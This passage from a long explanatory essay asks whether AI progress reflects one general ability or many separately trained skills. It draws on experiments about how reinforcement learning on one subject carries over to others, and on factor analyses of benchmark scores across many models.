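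- *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics did less damage to other skills than training on worked examples did, but the gains outside mathematics were limited.

The most informative experiment is by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a puzzle about moving coloured boxes to matching targets, the Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while the Gemma model's fell.

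Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. Reinforcement learning makes a model choose more often the strategies that worked in training, and this preference spills over to tasks that look similar to the model. In an idealised version, where the model always succeeds if it picks a valid strategy, its chance of success on a new task after training is

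π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S)

Here S is the set of strategies that training favours for such a task, M is the set that would solve it, and π₀ is the probability the model gave to strategies before training. Suppose a model facing a planning problem works backwards from the goal 30% of the time, tries options one by one 50% of the time, and copies a familiar example 20% of the time. Training on mathematics favours the first two strategies and eliminates copying. Success then rises from 30% to 37.5% if working backwards is the only strategy that solves the problem, but drops from 20% to zero if copying is the only one that does.

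Training a shared network on one subject can therefore improve or worsen its performance on others. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and in *When Domains Interact* used small models, with between 4 and 14 billion weights, and carry-over may be stronger in the much larger models that people use every day. Nobody has established that carry-over between chemistry and planning is strong enough to support the view that one general ability drives most progress.

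Finally, Alexander argues from history. For decades, many researchers tried to build linguists' knowledge of grammar and meaning into their programs. Alexander credits OpenAI with ignoring that work and training one huge network on as much text as possible, which he says produced a system that uses language almost perfectly. He cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" is that clever hand-built designs lose to more computing power and data, and a joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of language processing, that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Alexander gives no measurements, but for language the history broadly supports him, since a single model now does the work of many specialised systems.

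This history shows that a general method works, but a general method need not produce a general ability. The same method could produce one network that translates and another that plays Go, with neither able to do the other's task. The view also requires that, within a single network, improvement at one task carries over to others.

### A passing stage

If they do carry over, the lopsided system is a stage that AI passes through. Suppose general ability is a quantity G that starts at zero, and that each unit of it adds three points to knowledge but only one to planning. The system from the earlier example, with 70 for knowledge and 30 for planning, then develops like this:

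knowledge = 70 + 3G
planning = 30 + G

When general ability, G, is 10, the system's knowledge score matches the best human's 100, and its planning score is 40. As G rises from there, the system knows more than any human but plans worse than an ordinary adult, until G reaches 20 and its planning score reaches the ordinary adult's 50. If G rises by five units a year, this stage lasts two years. The gap between the system's knowledge and planning scores grows to 80 points over that time, so a widening gap is compatible with the view that one general ability drives most progress.

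The length of the stage depends heavily on how much general ability improves planning. If each unit of G adds only 0.2 points to planning, the stage lasts 18 years. If it adds nothing, the stage ends only when developers train planning separately. Better scores on formal planning problems fit the prediction, but direct training on such problems could also produce them.

*Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* offers one reason to expect that the stage in which AI knows more than any human but still fails at planning will be short. Reeves takes seriously the idea that all human intelligence, from the least able person to the greatest genius, occupies a narrow band on the scale of what is possible. A system whose general ability was rising fast might then cross that band before anyone got used to its uneven abilities. But the stage could still be long if planning ability hardly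 improves.

Alexander expects a large enough network to be smarter than humans in many ways, but "maybe not" in every way. He also makes an exception for specialised animals such as birds, which navigate by instinct far better than their general ability would suggest. Some of an ordinary adult's competence may be similarly specialised. If evolution tuned people to notice what a situation requires, a machine could far exceed them in general ability and still lack that skill.

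### People and machines may correlate for different reasons

Pinker's objection that the correlations in people may have a cause that machines lack applies directly to this view. After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what the human cause is. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues compare two ways of understanding a general factor, or g, in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017). It could be like temperature, which makes several thermometers agree because it affects them all, or like an economic index, which goes up when businesses do well but doesn't make them do well. If g is like the index, it summarises people's abilities without causing any of them.

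Abilities could correlate without a single cause in two ways. Different tests may use some of the same basic mental processes, so that no test measures just one ability. Or abilities may help each other grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier and better reasoning helps a person learn words. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* provides some evidence for this second explanation. The study tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary.

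Van der Maas and colleagues show that mutual help can produce exactly the same correlations as a single general factor. In their model, each ability grows until it settles at

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij · x_j

where K_i is the level it would reach alone, and M_ij is how much each point of another ability j adds to it. The K's are unrelated to one another. With ten abilities and every M_ij equal to 0.08, any two abilities correlate at about 0.58 if the K's vary equally. But if training raises only the K for knowledge, enough to lift knowledge by 30 points, planning rises by less than seven. A system that started at 70 and 30 would end up at 100 and about 37. Fairly strong correlations are therefore compatible with carry-over too weak to prevent lopsidedness.

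Any of three features of AI development could also make models' scores rise together without improvement in one ability causing improvement in another. Krakauer points out that AI models, unlike people in a psychological study, come in a sequence in which developers try to make each better than the last, so early ones are bad at everything and late ones good at everything. Models also learn from much the same text, and laboratories optimise them for well-known tests.

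People who hold this view can answer that a model's abilities share weights, training text and a computing budget, which is enough to make them correlate even without whatever causes the correlation in humans. This is a good reply to the claim that machine abilities have no reason to correlate, but it doesn't show how much of the correlation would remain if a laboratory spent its budget mainly on chemistry.

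### The chess program

Game-playing programs challenge this view more directly. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which Alexander finds surprisingly low for the best player on earth but surprisingly high for someone who stood out only for chess. Deep Blue reached the top in chess without any such general ability, so perhaps a machine could do the same in chemistry.

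Deep Blue is a poor model for ChatGPT because IBM's engineers built it for chess, so it had no opportunity to become good at anything else. The mechanism described here requires a network that learns from a wide variety of material, as an AI that surpassed the specialists in every field would have to. But a general model can also receive a lot of narrow training. Reinforcement learning on chemistry problems with checkable answers, for example, could make a model exceptionally good at those problems while its other abilities remain ordinary.

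Spearman found somewhat lower correlations between subjects at Columbia University than at his preparatory school, and he attributed this to students choosing a group of subjects and concentrating on those. The link between abilities may weaken in AI models for the same reason if laboratories concentrate training on chemistry and code.

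## The view that each skill has to be trained for

Google's table of results for its Gemini 3 model showed it in first place on nineteen benchmarks, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Tables like this are now routine. On the third view, they are what we should expect from companies that work on everything at once, so they are not the good evidence for a general ability that they appear to be. Similarly, a city's schools, roads and hospitals may all improve in the same decade because the city had more money and spent some on each, not because improving one improved the others.

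People who hold this view think that abilities are largely separate and that each one improves when developers train for it. They think knowledge and planning have improved together so far because developers want both. If developers stopped working on planning, or couldn't find a way to train it, planning would stay about where it was while knowledge kept improving.

### Deep and contingent worlds

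Epoch AI describes two worlds we might be living in. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only improve that one ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and the work that improves one does nothing for the rest. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on each one.

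Ordinary benchmark scores look much the same in both. Suppose a laboratory has a budget B. In the deep world it buys general ability G, and the score on ability i is some fixed multiple of G. In the contingent world the laboratory spends a share s_i of the budget on ability i, and each unit of spending adds c_i points:

deep: x_i = a_i · G
contingent: x_i = c_i · s_i · B

If the shares stay the same from one model to the next, every score rises in proportion to B in the contingent world and to G in the deep world, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which formula is correct. The formulas give different results only when a laboratory changes the shares. If it cuts the share for planning to zero, planning stops improving in the contingent world but keeps improving in the deep one.

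Laboratories differ a little in their priorities, and Epoch AI sees a trace of this in the data. Anthropic concentrated on making its Claude models good at programming tasks that they carry out by themselves, and those models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as weak evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since it would be an odd use of money if general training were enough. But this specialised training could still do a lot to improve other skills.

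Past AI systems also give mixed evidence about which of the two worlds we live in. Text prediction has succeeded at one language task after another, which fits the deep world. But AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else, which fits the contingent world.

If each skill has to be trained for, a developer that neglects planning could easily build a system that knows as much as the best chemist but plans no better than a child. Developers could also easily avoid this if planning can be trained. How likely such a system is therefore depends on which abilities developers can't or won't train.

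### Why some abilities would lag

Some abilities are hard to train because no program can score the attempts. Toner's example of the parent with the summer camps is one case. Business strategy is another, since it may take years to find out whether a strategy worked.

Long projects are also harder to train for, as Steve Newman explains in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, August 2025). When a program marks a model's attempt at a task as a success or a failure, training gets roughly one bit of information, however long the task takes. A thousand one-minute tasks take less than 17 hours to run one after another, but a thousand month-long projects take 83 years. A laboratory could run the projects side by side and finish in a month, but it would still have to pay for 83 years of computing. Splitting a project into short subtasks only partly helps, because a programmer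 who finishes a subtask also understands the whole project slightly better, and that understanding is lost if each subtask goes to a separate agent that forgets everything afterwards.

A model may also lack the context a job requires. Toner contrasts a code base, which a programmer can paste into a model's input, with the work of a colleague who manages grant money at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals, know which guidance documents are out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. Much of this isn't written down. Toner expects that a developer who built a system to do this job at Georgetown would have to start again for the next university. Newman similarly observes that people in new jobs are slow at first because they don't know where anything is. He writes that current models do everything in their first hour on the job.

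Toner also expects uneven performance where someone is trying to make the system fail, as in military work or anything open to the public internet, and where a task is partly physical. An event planner can do most of the job on a screen but does it better after walking through the venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts that don't quite work and has to find out why. She doubts that a system without decades of such tinkering could advise him as well as an experienced colleague does over video.

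Commercial demand also matters. Companies pay for code and legal research, but hardly anyone would pay extra for a model because it notices that a car has to be at the repair shop. Many would, however, stop paying for a model that kept missing such things.

These obstacles hardly affect formal planning, because a program can write the problems and check the plans, and each problem fits into the model's input. On the third view, formal planning should therefore improve quickly once developers decide to train it. Everyday competence faces nearly all the obstacles, and it is more like a huge number of small, rarely needed skills than a single one. If learning one skill doesn't carry over to others, a model that has learned to take the car to the repair shop may still not realise that the dog has to come along to the vet.

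One objection is that AI systems will soon do AI research and then fix whatever they are bad at. Toner thinks this might be right. In the contingent world, automated research would make each ability easier to train without making the abilities any more connected. It might remove the shortage of practice tasks, because AI could write them. It would help less with missing feedback, since an AI researcher would also need a way to find out whether a family's summer went well.

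### Putting everything in distribution

A task is in distribution for a model if it resembles the model's training data. Newman has asked how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", which Epoch AI quotes as one of the trillion-dollar questions. If this approach can take them all the way, developers could build a competent machine by training each ability separately.

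People don't need separate training for every skill. Newman points out that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow in 2025. One of his readers objected that learning to drive really takes a human about fifteen years, counting from birth. That is a fair correction, but it also supports the point that skills carry over, because the teenager spent those years walking, playing and crossing roads, and nearly all of it helped with driving. Sutskever's remark that models generalise dramatically worse than people concerns this kind of carry-over. If he is right, models need direct practice at many things that people learn without it.

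Newman wonders whether the same weakness explains how language models hold so many facts. By common estimates, the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion weights, yet GPT-4 holds far more facts than any person. Newman speculates that models may learn things in a shallower form that takes up less room but is harder to apply to anything new. If so, the way a system stores its knowledge would be part of the reason it has trouble using it.

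He also doubts the plan of training copies of a model on the job in every occupation and then merging what they learn. Training one copy as an accountant and another as a therapist will change their weights in different directions, and nobody knows whether those changes can be combined. The accountant copy will also have learned its clients' confidential information, which merging could pass on.

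Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how much developers can cover in training. But if each skill has to be trained for, they have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, so abilities improve across the board only as long as investment keeps growing. A gap between knowledge and planning could then last because closing it would cost more than anyone wanted to spend.

### What training on one subject does for others

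How much training is needed depends on how much training in one skill improves others. The experiments described so far gave mixed results on this. Several other experiments bear more directly on planning and everyday tasks.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. In most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. They carried over consistently better in models tuned with reinforcement learning than in models tuned to copy worked solutions.

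For a controlled comparison, Huan and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 mathematics problems. This 14-billion-weight model had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and others to imitate a larger model's solutions. The tests included ACPBench, a set of questions about actions and planning, and MC-TACO, which tests commonsense about time, such as whether a vacation takes longer than a walk. Reinforcement learning raised the planning score from 10.7% to 65.4% and the score for commonsense about time from 67.7% to 74.0%. Imitation raised the planning score just as much, but in one version it lowered the score for commonsense about time to 38.2%.

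Most of the 55-point gain in planning from training on mathematics alone is probably an artefact, so it is weaker evidence for a general ability than it appears. In 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the same model on problems from the same collection, and its planning score rose from 54.3% to 66.1%. Their final score was almost the same as Huan's, so the two studies differ mainly in the model's starting score. One possible explanation is that the untrained model in Huan's study often failed to give its answers in the form the scoring program required, a problem that practice at answering any kind of question could fix.

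The low starting score also inflates the measure of carry-over that Huan and colleagues use. They calculate the gain on each benchmark as a fraction of the starting score, average these fractions within each group of benchmarks, and divide:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

The planning score's rise from 10.7 to 65.4 is a relative gain of 511%, which far outweighs the other three benchmarks in the group. The paper reports an index of 79.6 for reasoning tasks outside mathematics, though its rounded scores give about 84. If the planning score had started at 54.3 instead, with everything else the same, the index would be only about 14.

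Gemma is a useful comparison because Google had already trained it to follow instructions. In the experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the same mathematics training lowered Gemma's planning score from 69.3% to 65.0% and its score for common sense about time from 76.5% to 68.1%. Qwen's planning score had risen to about 65% after this training, but Gemma's fall makes it hard to argue that mathematics reliably teaches planning.

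Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared more subjects. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, reading tables, and predicting what a piece of code will output. They trained some copies of two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems from a single subject, and other copies on a mixture of all six. The models improved noticeably at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects, but barely improved at logic, tables and code prediction unless they were trained on those subjects directly. The researchers suspect this is because the first three subjects are common in the text models first learn from, so later training of any kind can bring out what a model already has.

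None of the Guru tests covered planning or household tasks. The closest is probably the zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out which person or thing belongs in which position. The two models trained on the full collection, including these puzzles, scored 39% and 45%. Five models that other groups had trained on mathematics or science, also with 7 or 32 billion weights, scored between 0.1% and 1.2%. The scoring gives credit for partly correct answers, so scores this low may again reflect answers in the wrong form as well as poor reasoning. *When Domains Interact* found the same pattern for puzzles and reports about 30% accuracy after training on them.

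The experiments closest to everyday life put a model in a simulated environment where it has to act. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used four such environments. In one, the model does household tasks with commands such as "open fridge". The others are an online shop, a science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights in one environment at a time and tested it in all four, with three repetitions. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model completed.

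| Trained on | Household | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them (starting point) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training in an environment raised the model's score there a lot, but all twelve scores in the other environments fell. Practice at a planning puzzle made the model slightly worse at housework. Practice at housework nearly halved its score in the laboratory, which is more surprising because the tasks there involve similar handling of objects. The model had seen demonstrations from three of the environments before this training. Without those demonstrations, four of the six scores that the researchers could compare fell, and the other two rose slightly.

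Liu and colleagues found that the realism of a training environment had little effect on how well a model kept its other skills. Training on Sokoban, the least realistic environment, damaged other skills less than training on household tasks. The environments that preserved other skills best required long plans and gave the model a lot of information to sort through. Adding irrelevant details during training, such as the colour of a wall, reduced the damage in most cases.

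*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports somewhat more favourable results. Training on household tasks raised scores on those tasks by 79 points for a model with 3 billion weights and 65 points for one with 7 billion. In environments the models had never seen, the average gains were 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. Scores fell sharply for some combinations of training and test environments. For example, after training in BabyAI, another simulated environment, the larger model's success rate at online shopping dropped from 28.6% to 10.3%.

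### The general-ability reply

People who believe in a general ability can accept nearly all these results and reply that some skill still carried over. In the experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen gained 11.8 points in planning without practising any planning problems, about as much as its average gain across four mathematics benchmarks. Even Gemma's losses are less clear than they look. On BoxNet, a puzzle about moving coloured boxes, mathematics training reduced Gemma's success on a single attempt from 9.1% to 7.3%. But with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, the share it solved at least once rose from 16% to 30%, and Qwen's share rose from 34% to 51%. However, Cheng, Huang and colleagues show that this share can rise when training only makes a rare existing strategy more common.

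The experiments are also much narrower than what laboratories do. A model that practises in one simulated house can score well by learning the quirks of that house. If it practises in thousands of different settings, quirks help less and general methods help more. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues on these grounds that developers need more environments rather than more tasks in the same one. Some evidence points the same way:

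- In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), 20,000 programming problems improved a model's mathematics more when they came from four kinds of exercise than when they all came from one.
- Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training raised its planning score from 66.1% to 72.1%, and its commonsense about time from 63.5% to 71.7%.
- The Guru models that trained on all six subjects did about as well in each as models that had trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better.

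This gives some support to the general-ability view, but a defender of the third view would expect much of it too, because more varied training makes any given test more likely to resemble something in the training set. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a test unlike anything in a very broad training set.

There is little sign so far that carry-over grows with the size of the model. The gains in unseen environments were almost identical at 3 and 7 billion weights, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues found much the same pattern across subjects at 32 billion weights as at 7 billion. Larger models might still show it, since GPT-4, if the estimate of its size is right, was more than fifty times as large as the biggest model in any of these experiments.

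### What the three views predict

Epoch AI proposes testing a model on something unusual that it wasn't trained for, and checking whether the result matches its general level. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention than tests they pass, which makes failures look more common than they are.

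The test is still worth running, because most published scores fit both the second and third views. The table below states each view in a fairly pure form, though many people hold a mixture of them.

| | Many separate abilities | One general ability | Each skill has to be trained for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation among scores | Patchy, since good results on one ability say little about another | Strong, even for abilities that no developer works on | Strong for abilities that all developers work on, weak for the rest |
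| Result on an unusual, untrained test | Hard to predict from other scores | About as good as the model's other scores | Poor at first, then a sharp rise once developers train for it |
| Trend in planning | May stall while knowledge rises | Rises along with knowledge, perhaps slowly | Rises fast where a program can check the plan, slowly elsewhere |
| Everyday failures | Some may last indefinitely | Become rarer in general, including kinds nobody has reported | Reported kinds disappear, but new kinds keep turning up |

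## Do the scores of AI models move along one dimension?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others too. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was nearly as high between different kinds of benchmark, such as mathematics and coding, as within one kind (0.68 versus 0.79). Epoch AI's notes on its method reverse these two figures.

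We should expect agreement like this if one general ability drives most progress, but also if developers train for everything at once. To learn more, researchers use methods that psychologists developed for human tests to estimate how much of the difference between models a single quantity can account for, and whether adding more quantities accounts for more of it.

### From a table of scores to a single number

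Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Chemistry | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 50 |

Models D and E score higher than A, B and C on every test, but the order of A, B and C varies from test to test. Scores on any two tests correlate at 0.7.

Before applying principal component analysis, a researcher subtracts each test's average from its scores and divides the results by the scores' standard deviation, a measure of spread. Each test then has a variance of 1, so the total variance of the three tests is 3. The rescaled scores no longer show that all five models do worst at code.

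The first principal component is the weighted sum of these standardised scores that varies most across models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the weights are equal, and the component has a variance of 2.4, or 80% of the total. A, B and C have the same value on it, although, compared with the other models, A's best subject is code, B's is law and C's is chemistry. Those differences account for the remaining 20% of the variance.

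Statisticians call the variance of a component its eigenvalue. If all p tests correlate equally with one another, at r, there is a simple formula for the largest one:

largest eigenvalue = 1 + (p − 1)r

The formula works because each row of the correlation table contains a single 1, for the test's correlation with itself, and p − 1 copies of r. With three tests and r = 0.7, it gives the 2.4 above. Dividing by p gives the first component's share of the variance, r + (1 − r)/p, which approaches r as the number of tests grows. A large first component therefore mostly reflects strong correlations between the tests. The share also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 62.5% with four tests and 51% with forty.

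Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. Each standardised score z on test j is the model's level on a shared factor, f, times a loading λ for that test, plus a part e that is peculiar to the test:

z_j = λ_j · f + e_j

The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. For every pair to correlate at 0.7, each loading has to be √0.7, or about 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of the variance. The component accounted for 80% because it also included some of the variance specific to each test.

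Even random numbers produce a first component with an eigenvalue above 1, because some columns always correlate by chance. In parallel analysis, a researcher generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in, say, 95% of them. Under Kaiser's rule, an older and usually looser method, the researcher keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

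### Twelve benchmarks, one factor

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied these methods to the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on all models in the same harness. The data, from 6 July 2026, cover 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

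Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic because they imitate paid work. GDPval compares the quality of work on professional tasks. In Terminal-Bench, models complete jobs by typing commands into a computer, and in two tests from the τ-Bench family, they deal with a simulated customer while following a company's rules. The other eight benchmarks cover subjects such as graduate-level science, research code and long documents. None of the twelve tests formal planning, though handling a bank customer's request over many steps presumably requires some planning.

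The twelve benchmarks have an average rank correlation of 0.79. The largest eigenvalue of their ordinary correlation matrix is 9.53, which accounts for 79.4% of the variance. It would be 9.69 if every pair correlated at exactly 0.79, though this comparison is approximate because it mixes rank and ordinary correlations. Parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those from random tables of the same size, kept one factor. The largest eigenvalue was far above 1.79, the 95th percentile for random tables, while the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

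Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, about an hour before capturing the data, but the plan was publicly deposited later.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the variance that the tests share | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% | Yes |
| Removing the date trend shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
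| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | All four load mainly on one retained factor | No separate factor retained | No |
| Several factors predict an economic benchmark better than one index | Clear gain overall and on most of the four | Clear gain overall and on three | Yes, with linear methods |

Zhu computed the 74.5% share of the common variance in a version with three factors, two more than parallel analysis supports, because a single factor's share would be 100% by definition. It doesn't mean much either way that the 14.9-point drop missed the 15-point threshold, because the uncertainty runs from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33, and the drop was 24.1 points with one row per model instead of one per configuration.

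The economic benchmarks did not form their own factor, which bears on whether practical work is a separate ability from knowledge. In the three-factor version, all four loaded mainly on the same factor. But a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers also loaded on it, at 0.69, which is more than either of the customer-service tests did. Graduate-level science questions loaded almost entirely on a different factor. So even when Zhu forced the scores into three factors, these did not neatly separate knowledge from practical work.

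Zhu left out one benchmark at a time, extracted factors from the other eleven using four-fifths of the models, and used those factors to predict the missing benchmark for the remaining fifth. A plain average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work.

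These gains came from linear methods, which add up the factors with fixed weights. With two methods based on decision trees, the extra factors made the predictions worse on all four economic benchmarks. Zhu trusts the linear methods more because they fitted better, which seems reasonable with so few models. A more serious limitation is that the eleven predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks, so the test didn't measure how well academic scores alone would have predicted practical ones.

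Only one factor survived parallel analysis, although three gave better predictions. These results are compatible because a second dimension can be too small to stand out from random noise in a table of 96 rows and still improve predictions by a few percentage points.

Some models also scored quite far from what their other scores predicted. On GDPval, Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched off did more than one standard deviation better than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick were among those that did notably worse than predicted. One dimension therefore describes the models well as a group, but an individual model's abilities can still be uneven.

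### Newer and bigger models

Release date matters because scores can correlate simply because newer models are better at everything. Suppose two abilities are completely unrelated among models of the same year, but the average of both rises by d standard deviations from one year to the next. If a researcher pools equal numbers of models from the two years, the abilities correlate at

r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

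If scores rise by four standard deviations from one generation to the next, r is 0.8, about the same as in Zhu's data. So scores can correlate strongly across generations of models even if they don't correlate at all within a generation.

Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own correlations. Its data on the length of tasks models can complete run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. A test of long stories covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough together for benchmarks to rank them differently.

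Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five well-known tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and code. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and every pair of tests still correlated positively. In Zhu's data, subtracting the trend reduced the leading factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. Most of the pattern remained in both cases, so models that score well for their release date on one test tend to do so on others.

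However, subtracting the trend would remove much of the evidence for a general ability if that ability improved from year to year and raised every score. The adjusted figures are useful for comparing models of the same age, but they can't explain why scores rose over time.

Krakauer also thinks that the general factor has weakened. He divided the years into four periods and computed the first component within each, using four tests:

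| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with models that reason at length before they answer, and Krakauer suggests that these models caused abilities to diverge. That would fit with laboratories concentrating on what they can train by reinforcement. But the 64% figure is based on four models, and he describes the result as provisional. When he added models one at a time from oldest to newest, the share never fell below 90%. The two calculations are compatible because models from the same period have more similar scores, so the same departures from a single dimension make up more of the differences between them.

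He finds further signs of specialisation by removing the first component and correlating what is left. In the five-test data, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. When p tests correlate about equally, removing their first component leaves correlations that average −1/(p − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests, so the negative average doesn't show that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Advanced mathematics still correlated with hard science questions, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming, at 0.53.

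Newer models also tend to be bigger. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 publicly available models on 19 kinds of question, from spotting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. Correlations between scores on different kinds of question ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaged 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the number of weights in the model and correlated the prediction errors. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so among models of the same size, those that did well on one kind of question still had a moderate tendency to do well on others.

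In a standard factor analysis of these data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Kearns preferred a version that let model size influence abilities and also transformed the scores, so that a gain from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The largest factors then had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Transforming the scores without allowing for size gave nearly the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the drop from 72% came mainly from the transformation and is not evidence that the dominant factor reflected model size. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation instead raised the leading factor's share to 92%. The share of a general factor therefore depends a lot on how researchers express the scores, and we shouldn't give much weight to a difference like that between 60% and 75%.

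### Abilities that stray from the general factor

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on a wider collection of benchmarks, all created since 2023, and found that the first component accounted for only about half the variance. By the formula above, the average correlation between those benchmarks can't be much more than 0.5. The median correlation of 0.73 comes from a smaller set of benchmarks that had enough models in common. Many models had scores on only some of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models, so the shares of variance for the first component and the rest are approximate.

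A second component was on the borderline of what random data would produce. Models score higher on it if they do well on benchmarks such as working in a simulated company, operating a computer and building factories in the game Factorio, and lower if they do well on tests of video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was at the opposite end.

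This second component is small but relevant to planning, because the tasks that favoured Claude are among those in the collection that most require a model to keep pursuing a goal over many steps. If the component is real, strong models from the same period differed on such tasks by more than their general level would predict. Because this only compares models with each other, it doesn't show that GPT-5 was worse at these tasks than an ordinary adult, or that the Claude models were good at them.

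Epoch AI's proposal to try models on something unusual has a rough counterpart in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, the study in which one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores. Its researchers also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people:

- In Raven's matrices, a three-by-three grid of patterns has one cell missing, and the model has to work out what belongs there.
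- In a search task, tokens are hidden in boxes, and the model has to find them without reopening boxes it could have ruled out.
- In a card-sorting task, the rule for matching cards changes without warning, and the model has to notice from the feedback.

Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.97, but the two scores are clearly related. This supports the idea of a general ability, since laboratories probably don't put much effort into training models to sort cards. A completely new test would give stronger support, because these tests are famous and the models' training data may include a great deal about them.

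Scores on the matrices presented as images had almost no correlation with the general average (0.09). The plausible range is very wide, from about −0.6 to 0.7, so a moderate correlation remains possible. But across six of the models, scores on the image matrices correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles from the series that includes ARC-AGI-3. Visual reasoning therefore looks like a better candidate for a separate ability than card sorting. Several models did much better on the text versions of these tests, which suggests that at least part of their difficulty was in reading the images.

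### Why some studies find one factor and others eight

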